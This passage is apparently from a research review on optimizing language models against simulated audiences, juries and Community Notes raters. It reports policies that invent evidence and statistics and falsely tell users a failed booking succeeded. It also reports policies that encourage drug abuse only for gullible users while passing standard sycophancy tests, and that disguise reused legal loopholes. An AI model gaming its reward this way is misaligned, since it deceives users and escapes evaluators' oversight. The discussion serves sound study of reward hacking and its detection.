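| Missing dissent within groups | Yes, for answers that suit the typical persona | Yes | Yes |
| Liking for hooks such as questions | Yes, in the prompted 8-billion-parameter model | Uncertain | Yes |
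| Indifference to whether an answer disagrees with the reader | Sometimes | No; it varies by simulator | Yes |
| Acceptance of identity clichés | Plausibly | Within the group concerned | Seldom, unless the prompt mentions the group |
| Excessive harshness about offensive text | No | In many instruction-tuned models | Yes, but it lowers the score |
| Preference for an answer's position on the screen | Only in a favored position | Uncertain | No, if the developer randomizes the order |

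Agreeable text comes first partly because ordinary training already encourages it. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, training on real people's ratings made the models more sycophantic, more likely to try to build a relationship with the user, and wordier. The participants rewarded this behavior, so some of the approval a policy gains by being agreeable is real. Correcting the simulator would remove only the approval that real people would not give. If people would withdraw their own approval after seeing the long-term effects, that approval is panel error.

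Missing dissent ranks almost as high because it affects every answer that expresses a popular opinion. It can also make other errors worse, because when personas resemble each other, a phrase that wrongly persuades one will probably persuade the rest. Excessive harshness ranks near the bottom as a target for exploitation, but it can make the first flaw more rewarding to exploit by lowering the scores of frank answers and leaving bland ones as the safest choice.

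Exposure allows a more exact comparison. It predicted the first flaw exploited in the mathematics experiments by Lyu and colleagues. Suppose a simulated panel wrongly accepts 60% of answers that contain an identity cliché, such as assuming that a blind citizen cares mainly about accessibility, but only 0.5% of the policy's answers contain one. The panel wrongly accepts only 15% of answers that offer bland agreement, but these make up 20% of the policy's answers.

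$$0.60 \times 0.005 = 0.003 \qquad\qquad 0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.03$$

Out of 256 answers, the panel would on average wrongly approve about eight bland agreements and fewer than one cliché. The policy should therefore find bland agreement first, even though a cliché is four times as likely to be wrongly approved. The policy gains little from either pattern on questions where honest answers usually win approval.

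Once bland agreement becomes common, the cliché may take over because its acceptance rate is higher, provided the policy still writes it occasionally. The order can also differ between sets of prompts. If the policy writes the cliché in 10% of its answers to users who mention being blind, its exposure on those prompts is 0.06, twice that of bland agreement. An average over all prompts would hide this, so a developer needs to measure exposure separately for prompts in which users describe themselves.

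## Training runs against simulated audiences

In the comparisons of simulated and real people, no policy had adapted to its simulated readers. Four studies did train language models on simulated reactions. Three used simulated people, whose votes, ratings or changed beliefs served as the reward, and one used simulated institutions. In most settings the reward rose, and so did behavior that the researchers considered harmful, such as inventing facts, flattering users or exploiting legal loopholes. Where real people took part, they only checked how a model had labeled or interpreted the outputs, so none of the four studies measured real approval.

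### Votes from twenty film characters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models compete for customers, voters and social media users. The model being trained received a product description, a politician's biography or a news article and wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign speech or post. Its instructions were to stay faithful to the source. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, then read both versions, wrote down their thoughts and chose one.

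The twenty do not represent any population. Their descriptions come from *PRODIGy* (2023), a dataset of film dialogues with character biographies from fan sites and Wikipedia. One example is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and loves her dog.

El and Zou trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the version that most personas chose. Text feedback does this and also teaches the model to predict the thoughts the personas wrote down. Each trained model then wrote texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and simulated people chose between these and the untrained model's texts. GPT-4o checked both sets of texts for misconduct. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, and its ranges cover the two training methods.

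| Task | Contests won against the untrained model | Misconduct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1–50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3–1.4% |
| Elections | 52.4–53.0% | Populist language | 26.7% | 29.9–30.0% |
| Elections | 52.4–53.0% | Numbers not in the source | 5.7% | 7.0–7.2% |
| Social media | 55.4–57.5% | Numbers not in the source | 1.7% | 4.0–4.8% |
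| Social media | 55.4–57.5% | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.7–1.9% |

In sales, Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing, and it misrepresented the product in four or five more pitches out of 1,024. The paper's abstract pairs larger increases, 6.3% in sales and 14.0% in deceptive marketing, but both figures are for Llama, each from a different training method. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in misconduct.

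The result is much clearer for social media, where the number of Qwen's posts with unsupported figures rose from about 17 to between 41 and 49. In one case, the trained policy wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article reported at least 78 deaths. Llama's posts also won more votes after training (52.4–52.8%), but the share with unsupported figures fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%, so winning this audience did not require inventing numbers.

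El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. They drew these attributes uniformly at random, so this audience did not represent a population either. Populist language increased again for both models and both methods, by 14 to 25% relative to its starting rate. Other kinds of misconduct rose in some runs and fell in others. Qwen won 54.0–57.8% of the sales contests, but its rate of misrepresentation, initially 1.2%, was still only 1.2–1.3% after training. GPT-4o mini played both audiences, so changing only the persona descriptions can change which flaws training amplifies.

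The experiment applied little optimization pressure. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the better of two drafts gives a KL divergence of at most $\log 2 - 1/2 \approx 0.19$, compared with 1.84 for the best of 16. Fine-tuning may have moved the policy further than the selection did, but it was only one pass through the selected texts. The results show that some misconduct can increase very early in optimization, but not whether or where real approval would peak.

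### How to separate simulator error from panel error

People checked 100 of the misconduct labels in El and Zou's study and agreed with most. Nobody asked people to choose between the pitches, speeches or posts, so the invented details could have won votes because of simulator error, panel error or both.

The simulated audience saw the two competing texts but not the source behind them, so a persona could not check a trained policy's claim that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Real shoppers might have believed the claim too, but El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might reduce the misconduct.

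Two rounds of human judgment would separate simulator error from panel error. In the first, people choose between the trained and untrained models' texts under the same conditions as the simulated audience, without knowing which model wrote which. In the second, they see the source or a list of the false claims and choose again. If 57.5% of simulated people prefer the trained policy's posts, but only 52% of real people do in the first round and 44% in the second, the simulator error is 5.5 points and the panel error is 8 points. If people still prefer a populist speech after learning all the relevant facts, their preference counts as real approval, even if the researchers dislike the style.

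The first round need not be expensive. About 350 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of distinguishing a true preference of 57.5% from an even split, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At $1 each, they would cost about $350. Confirming Qwen's half-point gain in sales would take about 73,000 comparisons, so a developer should test the largest simulated gains first.

### A policy that singled out easily influenced users

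In an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when users differ in how easily a chatbot can influence them. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In most settings, the same model also played the users. Training made well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and they repeated it with new conversations until the ratings stopped improving.

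In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or it tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the trained chatbot strongly agreed with them, even when their views were extreme.

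The researchers designed these simulated users to give feedback that a chatbot could exploit, so the experiments cannot show how common such weaknesses are among real people. They do show how training changes a chatbot when users have them. The most important result comes from therapy-like conversations in which users wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. Williams and colleagues made only some of these users willing to reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while those of the other users implied independence.

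Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the policy learned to encourage them and to give the other 98% appropriate advice. It relied on clues in the users' descriptions, even when those descriptions didn't mention gullibility. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this policy and the original model, because the tests contained nothing that triggered the harmful behavior.

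Two remedies had limited success. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the test scores. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings in the booking setting, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues did not involve real users. They explained that repeated deployment would have been costly and, in settings such as therapy, ethically problematic. They cite a concurrent study in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. The booking task would be a safe way to test their own result with real people. Participants could rate the conversation first as the simulated users saw it, and again after learning that the booking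 had failed. The difference between the simulated ratings and participants' first ratings would be simulator error, and any drop in approval from the first rating to the second would be panel error.

### When panelists differ in how easily they are fooled

A public panel gives a policy less opportunity to target individuals. In Williams and colleagues' study, the model wrote each response for one user, who alone judged it, while all of a panel's members judge the same answer. Williams and colleagues note that a model without information about its annotators can only use tricks that work on average. A policy also gains little by agreeing with one user about conscription if half of the panel disagrees with that user.

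Targeting becomes possible again if the developer matches the panel to the user. For example, simulated young men might judge the answer to a young man who asks about national service, or each region might have its own panel. The prompt would then give the policy information about its judges. Averages over all prompts could hide the resulting manipulation, just as the standard tests did when 2% of users were susceptible.

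Even with one fixed panel, a few easily fooled members can influence training. Suppose an invented statistic convinces two of 100 simulated panelists and raises an answer's mean approval from 0.60 to 0.62. If the other three answers in its group all score 0.60, GRPO gives the misleading answer an advantage of 1.73. It would receive the same advantage if it had convinced 50 panelists, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If the other answers instead score 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, its advantage is only about 0.21. Easily fooled minorities should therefore matter most when the other answers to a prompt score nearly the same, which may become more common as training makes a policy's answers more alike. This prediction follows from the formula, and the experiments did not test it.

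A cross-group rule can strengthen the incentive because it gives more weight to errors about the less favorable camp. If the statistic raises predicted approval of a one-sided case from 0.20 to 0.90 among ten of the 40 opponents of conscription, the panel's average rises by 0.07, but the opponents' average rises by 0.175.

A developer can look for this problem by keeping each panelist's score as well as the combined one. If most of the gain from training comes from a few simulated panelists, the developer can show the new answers to the people they represent. If those people reject the answers, the simulator predicted their views incorrectly. If they approve, they should judge again after seeing the relevant facts. Giving easily fooled people better information, rather than removing them, keeps the panel representative.

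### A stubborn juror and invented evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained a policy much harder and rewarded it for changing a simulated juror's mind. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. The policy acted as prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence that the juror could not see. They instructed it to be honest. The policy made three arguments, and after each one the juror stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The main reward was the final probability minus the initial one.

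The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as policies and used a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the juror. A neutral juror started at a probability of 0.5, while a stubborn one started at 0.1 and was instructed to demand overwhelming evidence and discount mere rhetoric. Training ran for 100 GRPO steps on 1,121 cases, with a small KL penalty, and testing used another 100 cases.

With the stubborn juror, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B to 0.86 for both, out of a possible 0.90. The juror's final estimate of the probability of guilt therefore averaged 0.96, so it must have ended above 50% in at least about 92% of cases, almost regardless of the strength of the evidence.

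Fabricated claims rose from about one to more than six per case. Qwen3-4B invented evidence in nearly all of its cases after training against the stubborn juror, and in 73% after training against the neutral one. Real evidence moves a stubborn juror less, so an invented confession may offer a greater advantage. In Lyu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, policies likewise exploited the judge only on problems where honest attempts rarely succeeded.

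Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 sets of arguments, adjusting for differences between cases, prompts and policies. Inventing evidence, distorting it, telling the juror what to believe and making ordinary logical arguments were all among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger shift, and the reward did not distinguish between them.

#### Would a real juror have believed it?

The policy benefited because the juror had little reason to suspect it of lying. The juror's instructions stated that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it revealed was always true. A simulated panelist with such an instruction would accept invented facts as true.

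Some of the inventions would probably not have persuaded people. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house, although the court records end in 1913. It also told the juror that the evidence raised the probability of guilt above 90%. A language model that has to output a probability may be more likely than a person to adopt a suggested number, especially since other simulated people have shown weak resistance to pressure. If so, part of the shift in belief comes from simulator error. However, people might well believe a more plausible invention, such as a handwritten confession.

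Wei and colleagues investigated whether the policy knew its claims were false. They extracted invented claims from its arguments and asked versions of the policy from different stages of training whether each claim was true. Later versions accepted more of the false claims than earlier ones did, and they made more mistakes when asked in the role of prosecutor. Yet at any given stage, the policy more easily recognized inventions produced late in training. The policy had become worse at noticing fabrications even as they became more obvious, so deliberate deception does not explain all of them.

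Human annotators reviewed a model's judgments about which forbidden strategies appeared in 30 sets of arguments and agreed with 95% of those judgments, but they did not act as jurors. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated receivers may not react as people do.

A simple first test would be to remove the instruction that all revealed evidence is true and measure how much the shift shrinks. Real participants could then read the case background and the arguments, and estimate the probability of guilt before and after seeing the actual list of evidence. If they are less convinced than the simulated juror before they see the list, the difference is simulator error. Any drop in their estimate because the list contradicts the prosecutor corresponds to panel error.

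### Which remedies reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues compared several ways to keep the policy persuasive without the forbidden strategies. One was to list 31 permitted and 11 forbidden strategies in the prompt. Another was to fine-tune the policy, before reinforcement learning, on 614 arguments that used none of the forbidden strategies and were written by either the policy or GPT-5.4-mini. A third was to subtract 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy that a separate judge found in the arguments. The table shows the reduction in the number of different forbidden strategies per case. Only the last two rows include reinforcement learning.

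| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the prompt | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Guidance and the policy's own clean examples | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Guidance and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Guidance and penalty, after 200 training steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini examples and penalty, after 200 steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

Guidance and clean examples worked poorly without the penalty. Once reinforcement learning started, the policies quickly returned to the forbidden strategies, although those trained on GPT-5.4-mini's examples used fewer than the others. The policies sometimes correctly described the forbidden strategies in their written reasoning and then used them in their arguments anyway.

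The best compromise combined guidance, examples from GPT-5.4-mini and the penalty. With all three, the shift in belief grew by 31.0% for Qwen3-4B and 48.5% for Qwen3-8B. With guidance and the penalty but no examples, it grew by about 27% and 26%, respectively. Without guidance or a penalty, it had grown by about 76% and 132%, so much of the original gain depended on strategies that the penalty discouraged. The examples seem to have helped because they contained effective, honest arguments that the models rarely found on their own.

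Training a policy to recognize fabrications made it nearly perfect at that task, but it used about as many forbidden strategies as before. The penalty reduced the forbidden strategies without making the policy much better at recognizing false claims.

The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced fabrication and distortion, possibly because it counted each type of strategy only once per case. The first invented fact in a case added 0.3 to the penalty, and any others added nothing. A developer could instead penalize each false claim, though a policy might then combine several inventions into a single claim.

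The same pattern appeared with Qwen3-14B and when a model from another company, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the juror. The remedies therefore do not depend on one juror model, but both jurors could share errors that people would not make. The main juror model also served as the judge that assigned the penalties, though as judge it had the important advantage of being able to compare the arguments with the list of evidence. For a question about conscription, a judge would need reliable sources on topics such as costs and recruitment. Even then, it could not decide whether an emotional appeal to duty is manipulation or a legitimate argument.

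### Testing whether a policy has learned its simulator's preferences

A rising reward could mean that a model has learned something true about its task or only something about the simulator. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested for this in 32 simulated rule systems based on real regulations. They removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write plans that scored well under the old rules. In an airline-ticket environment, for example, a plan could save money by booking a flight with a stop at the real destination and skipping the last leg.

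The simulator, Gemini-3-flash, translated each plan into predefined actions, worked out their consequences and calculated a score. The policy could see the rules and the scoring criteria but not the list of actions or the formulas for their effects. Without being told to look for loopholes, it rediscovered the ones that had prompted 61% of the historical amendments.

To check whether the policy had merely learned which plans the simulator scored highly, the researchers collected 441 pairs of plans written for identical prompts at the same stage of training. Only one plan in each pair had earned points. They asked the policy which plan would score higher, presenting each pair in both orders. It was right 53.7% of the time overall, 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so its answers mostly reflected a preference for whichever plan came first. Liu, Mou and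 colleagues take this as evidence that the policy did not succeed simply by exploiting the simulator's preferences.

The test rules out only that the policy could reliably predict the simulator's verdicts when asked. It does not rule out exploitation, because a policy might add a phrase that has earned rewards and still fail to favor plans containing it when asked to compare them. The answers also contained a small signal, since the policy chose the first plan 66.0% of the time when that plan was better and 58.5% of the time when it was worse.

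The human check is more direct evidence. Annotators read 64 plans from different stages of training, and 89.8% of their verdicts accepted the simulator's translation into actions as reasonable. For plans in which the simulator had found at least one action, the figure was 85.9%. The annotators did not see the consequences or the score, so the check could have missed errors in either. Training exploits errors in the highest-scoring plans first, so a developer would want a separate acceptance rate for those plans. The study also used rules instead of an audience, so it had no counterpart to panel error.

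Attempts to restrain the policy had little effect. Making the existing penalties in the scoring rules up to 20 times larger delayed the first successful loophole but hardly reduced the number found. During training, the researchers also added a rule against each loophole after the policy used it. In longer runs, the best scores leveled off early, but the policy kept finding new loopholes for 100 rounds. Some later plans reused an old mechanism, reworded so that it appeared to comply with the new rules. A developer who adds an instruction to a panel simulator after discovering each trick could face the same problem.

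For a public panel, testing the policy's behavior would be more informative than asking it to predict scores. The developer would collect pairs of answers that real panelists like equally but the simulator scores differently, then calculate how much more or less likely each answer became during training. If training favored the answer with the higher simulated approval in clearly more than half of the pairs, the policy would be following the simulator's errors, whether or not it could predict them. To detect the panelists' own errors as well, the developer would need them to judge the same answers again with the relevant facts in front of them.

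## Systems that select text with a simulated jury and then ask real raters

None of the training runs against simulated audiences measured real approval. A few other systems have measured it, but they apply less optimization. In each, a language model writes several texts, the system selects one using predicted human ratings, and real people then judge it. The first of these systems helped small groups agree on political questions. The most recent writes fact-checking notes for the social media platform X.

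### Statements for a divided group

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom for their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters generated 16 candidate statements from each group's opinions. A reward model then predicted how strongly each member would agree with each candidate, using only the question, the candidate and that member's written opinion. The system kept the candidate with the highest average predicted agreement, and the members rated it on a seven-point scale.

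Groups preferred these statements to those of a model that was only prompted in more than 70% of comparisons. However, the prompted model also lacked fine-tuning on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. To isolate the effect of the predictions, Bakker and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write a single statement without selection. The full system still did better, but selection helped less than fine-tuning, with a coefficient of 0.12 compared with 0.40 in their statistical model of the agreement ratings.

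The system sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling them. Those members agreed with the statement 0.47 points less than the others, but rated its quality about the same. The system was therefore responding to what the members had written, since a statement that succeeded only because it was bland would have pleased everyone equally.

Replacing the average with a rule that favors the least satisfied member did not reliably change the average or the lowest agreement. With only 16 candidates from one model, different rules may often pick the same statement or very similar ones. The choice of rule could matter more under stronger optimization.

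The successor to this system is the Habermas Machine. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes its method as a simulated election, in which a reward model predicts how each group member would rank the candidate statements. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that elects the candidate that beats every other head to head, if there is one. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the system writes revised versions and selects a winner again.

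Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as more informative, clear and unbiased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the preference at just over 56%. Tessler and colleagues also found that groups were less divided after using the system, but not after simply sharing opinions. These comparisons test the whole system, so they cannot show how much the simulated election contributed.

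*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports an objection by Volpe, who argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Making the simulator more accurate would not resolve this objection, which is about the system's goal rather than the quality of its predictions.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes scores each note by how much it appeals to raters beyond what partisan sympathy explains, which is the term $i_n$ in the bridging formula. Volunteer contributors rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0), and X shows the note publicly if its score exceeds about 0.40.

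Suppose that raters on one political side have a viewpoint factor of +1 and those on the other side −1, that nobody is unusually generous or strict, and that the constant $\mu$ in the scoring formula is 0.4. A partisan note receives "helpful" from all 90 raters on the first side and "not helpful" from all ten on the second. Its score $i_n$ and its slant $f_n$ must then satisfy

$$0.4 + i_n + f_n = 1 \qquad\qquad 0.4 + i_n - f_n = 0$$

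so the slant is 0.5 and the score is only 0.1, although the average rating is 0.90. A second note with an average rating of 0.85 on both sides has no slant and a score of 0.45. X would show the second note but not the first.

The real algorithm also pulls every score toward zero. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that this affects notes with few ratings most, because they provide too little evidence to overcome the pull. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it. A note can therefore fail to appear because people disliked it or because too few people rated it.

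Community Notes is useful for testing simulated juries because X publishes both the ratings and the scoring algorithm. Researchers can train simulated raters on millions of real judgments and compare the predicted scores with the real ones.

### Supernotes

X shows no Community Note on 91% of the posts for which contributors propose notes, because none wins enough support. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) tried to combine the existing notes on such posts into a better one. For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidates. The system simulated how a jury of randomly chosen contributors would rate them and selected the candidate with the highest Community Notes score. It also removed candidates that were argumentative, speculative or too long, or that contained new or broken links.

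Each simulated juror consists of two numbers estimated from a real contributor's past ratings, one for viewpoint and one for a general tendency to call notes helpful. A neural network combines these with numerical representations of the post and the note to predict the probability of each of the three ratings. De and colleagues trained the network on the older part of a set of 2.1 million ratings and tested it on the newer part. Its AUC was 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination.

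The researchers also tested whether the jury as a whole could identify which existing note on a post had the highest real score. It was right 70% of the time, nearly twice as often as random guessing. Its success rate was 76% for posts with two notes, 73% for those with three, and 49% for those with more. Choosing among 100 machine-written candidates is probably harder, since many convey the same information in similar words.

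In the main experiment, 42 participants from the United States, evenly divided between left and right, compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts without knowing which was which. They chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time and gave it an average rating of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for the existing note. However, De and colleagues only included posts where no existing note had yet won enough support and where the simulated jury scored the Supernote above both 0.40 and the best existing note. The advantage might be smaller on other posts.

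A Supernote can draw on several existing notes, which gives it an advantage even without a jury. To control for this, a second experiment had 20 participants compare each Supernote with a randomly chosen candidate from the same language model. They preferred the Supernote in 61.5% of 400 comparisons. The filters may have contributed, but the strictest one rejected only 8% of candidates. Even if people had always preferred the Supernote to those candidates, that would explain only about four of the 11.5 percentage points above 50%. This is good evidence that selecting with a simulated jury raised real approval.

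#### Why the likeliest verdict inflates the score

A simulator that predicts probabilities still has to turn them into ratings. The obvious method is to give each juror the most probable rating. Suppose every juror has a 60% chance of rating a note "helpful", a 25% chance of "somewhat helpful" and a 15% chance of "not helpful". This method records a unanimous "helpful" and an average rating of 1, although the expected average is only 0.725. A much better note, with a 95% chance of "helpful" from every juror, also averages 1, so the jury's ratings do not distinguish the two.

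De and colleagues found that this method inflated many scores, with a ceiling near 0.6, the score of a unanimous jury. They therefore drew each juror's rating at random according to the predicted probabilities. In the example, about 60 of 100 jurors then choose "helpful", 25 "somewhat helpful" and 15 "not helpful". Drawing ratings at random reduced the average error of the predicted scores from 0.16 to 0.09. This approach depends on accurate probabilities, and they checked that ratings predicted with a given probability occurred about that often.

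Using the most likely verdict as a training reward would have the same weakness as using a majority rule, because the model being trained would gain the most by exploiting small errors in predictions about undecided jurors.

Sampled verdicts have a weakness too, because luck affects the scores. In the example, the average rating from 100 jurors varies with a standard deviation of about 0.037. Among 100 equally good candidates, the winner would score about 0.09 too high by luck. A developer could avoid this by using each juror's expected rating, 0.725, instead of a sampled one. If the jurors' own numbers are fixed, a note's score is a weighted sum of their ratings, so expected ratings give the score that sampling would give on average.

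The Supernotes still seem to have scored higher with simulated raters than with real ones. Every Supernote in the main experiment had a simulated score above 0.40, but their average score from participants' ratings was 0.32. One would expect some of this gap of at least 0.08 from choosing the highest of 100 imperfect predictions. But the participants were paid survey takers, not Community Notes contributors, and only about five of them rated each Supernote. With so few ratings, the algorithm's pull toward zero may explain part of the gap. The Supernotes still beat the existing notes, which averaged 0.24, so the jury was better at ranking notes than at predicting whether one would pass X's threshold.

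### From selecting notes to training the writer

Supernotes left GPT-4o-mini unchanged. In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, which would use a similar predicted score as the reward for training the writing model. Their proposal includes no experiments. They expect such training to produce a bland style, so they suggest that the reward could also favor notes with an unusual style, framing or approach to research. But a bonus for novelty would encourage text unlike anything in the simulator's training data, and the simulator's predictions are least reliable for such text.

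Under the proposal, real people still decide which notes X shows, so a note that scores well only with the simulator would never reach the public. It would still waste raters' time, and Li and colleagues warn that AI writers could produce more notes than volunteers can rate.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest system in use. The system, Community Writer, first selects posts on which a note seems likely to succeed. Two models, Grok 4.20 with detailed instructions and CN Grok, then research each post and write up to three notes each. CN Grok is a version of Grok further trained on Community Notes data about what people had found helpful.

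Another learned model chooses the best note from each writer. The chosen notes then go through several filters, including a version of Grok trained to predict whether contributors will find a note helpful. Real raters judge the notes that pass, and their ratings determine whether X shows them. A further model monitors the ratings as they arrive and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

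Miller and colleagues do not specify how they trained CN Grok or how much the training changed the original model. They may have used predicted ratings as a reward, as Li and colleagues proposed, or trained it to imitate successful notes. The Community Writer therefore shows that a system shaped by past ratings can succeed with real raters, but not how far such a system can be optimized against predicted ratings before its real ratings fall.

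#### What the Community Writer achieved

In June 2026, the Community Writer supplied 41% of all notes proposed on X and 52% of those that X showed publicly. Its notes were thus about 1.6 times as likely to be shown as notes from other sources, and they used only 22% of contributors' ratings. All the authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they were evaluating their own system. The publication Indicator provides some outside support for the scale of AI writing. It counted visible notes from the first three weeks of May 2026 and found that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of them.

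Factors other than writing quality may also explain this success. The Community Writer chooses posts where success seems likely, and it often submits the first note, which gives raters more time to find it. It also deletes notes early if they are doing badly, which reduces its share of ratings because deleted notes stop collecting them.

The table covers its notes across X's four main feeds of candidate posts. The small feed contains the posts with the strongest demand for a note, and each larger feed requires less evidence of demand.

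| Feed | Posts with a draft note | Posts with a submitted note | Share of drafted posts submitted | Share of submitted posts with a note rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,938 | 1,969 | 28.4% | 10.5% |
| Large | 41,922 | 12,496 | 29.8% | 7.9% |
| XL | 69,857 | 14,124 | 20.2% | 9.6% |
| XXL | 76,787 | 8,981 | 11.7% | 10.5% |

The filters rejected the notes for about four in five posts with a draft, and over 90% of the notes that were submitted did not succeed. These failures do not necessarily mean that the filters chose notes real raters disliked. Across X, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, which is too few for X to show them. Human writers had a success rate of only 10.4%, even after Miller and colleagues excluded undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.

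A simulated jury always produces a complete set of ratings, but real volunteers can ignore a note. A developer who counted every unsuccessful note as a simulator error would therefore underestimate the simulator's accuracy. Comparing predicted and real ratings only for notes that many people rated would avoid this problem, but those notes tend to appear on prominent posts and may not be typical.

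The Community Writer's design could provide a cleaner test of CN Grok's training, because real raters judged some of its notes alongside notes on the same posts from Grok 4.20, which was prompted rather than specially trained. When notes from both writers passed the filters, the system submitted the CN Grok note and, on a random 10% of posts, could also submit the Grok 4.20 note. Miller and colleagues do not report how the two compared. This comparison would still miss any bad notes that the filters had removed, so a full test would also need a sample of unfiltered drafts.

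### A writer without training on ratings

The field study by Li and Bakker shows what an AI writer can achieve without such training. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence and GPT-5-mini wrote the notes. The only step based on past ratings was a check with one of X's models, which scores whether a draft addresses the post's claims without expressing opinions. Li and Bakker work at a university and ran their own system, though both had co-written the 2025 proposal with X staff.

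Between November 2025 and January 2026, their system published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. But X lets AI writers see a post only after enough users have flagged it, so the AI notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes.

To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Adjusting for differences between posts reduced the gap to about 0.02, which was still statistically significant. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties. In 54.4% of the rest, raters scored the AI note higher.

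This advantage depended on the raters' politics, which an average over all raters would not show. On the 0-to-1 scale, moderate and left-leaning contributors rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, but right-leaning contributors rated them only about 0.01 higher.

The AI writer also corrected posts that needed no correction, such as jokes and personal opinions. When raters scored a note below "helpful", they called it unnecessary in 36.6% of ratings for AI notes and 25.7% of ratings for human notes. A simulated jury that judged only a note's accuracy and tone would miss this flaw.

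R Street Institute's *New R Street Study* also concluded that AI writers outperform humans, based on 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. It covered 24 AI accounts, so it does not isolate the effect of any one training method. Li and Bakker's results suggest that careful prompting and filtering are enough for a small advantage over human writers, so the Community Writer's success is not strong evidence that it needed training on past ratings.

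### Notes revised with human feedback

X also tested using people's judgments more directly, without a simulated jury. In February 2026 it introduced collaborative notes, which a version of Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts.

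The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. A lack of ratings was again a major obstacle. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, even counting everyone who rated any version, so at least half had too few ratings to be shown.

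The improvement between versions is also less certain than it looks. X revises a note more readily after a bad verdict, which is partly due to chance, so the next version would probably score higher even if its text were no better. De and colleagues found that the notes with the lowest scores improved most and concluded that these notes had more room to improve, but chance would produce the same pattern. The raters also changed, since only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. A developer comparing versions of a policy with real raters should assign the raters to versions at random.

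Volunteer raters are also unrepresentative of the public. The people who rated collaborative notes were more politically polarized than other Community Notes raters and had given an average of 936 ratings, compared with 252 for the others. A simulator trained on their ratings would predict how committed volunteers react, which may differ from how the public reacts.

### Why mild selection does not settle what hard training does

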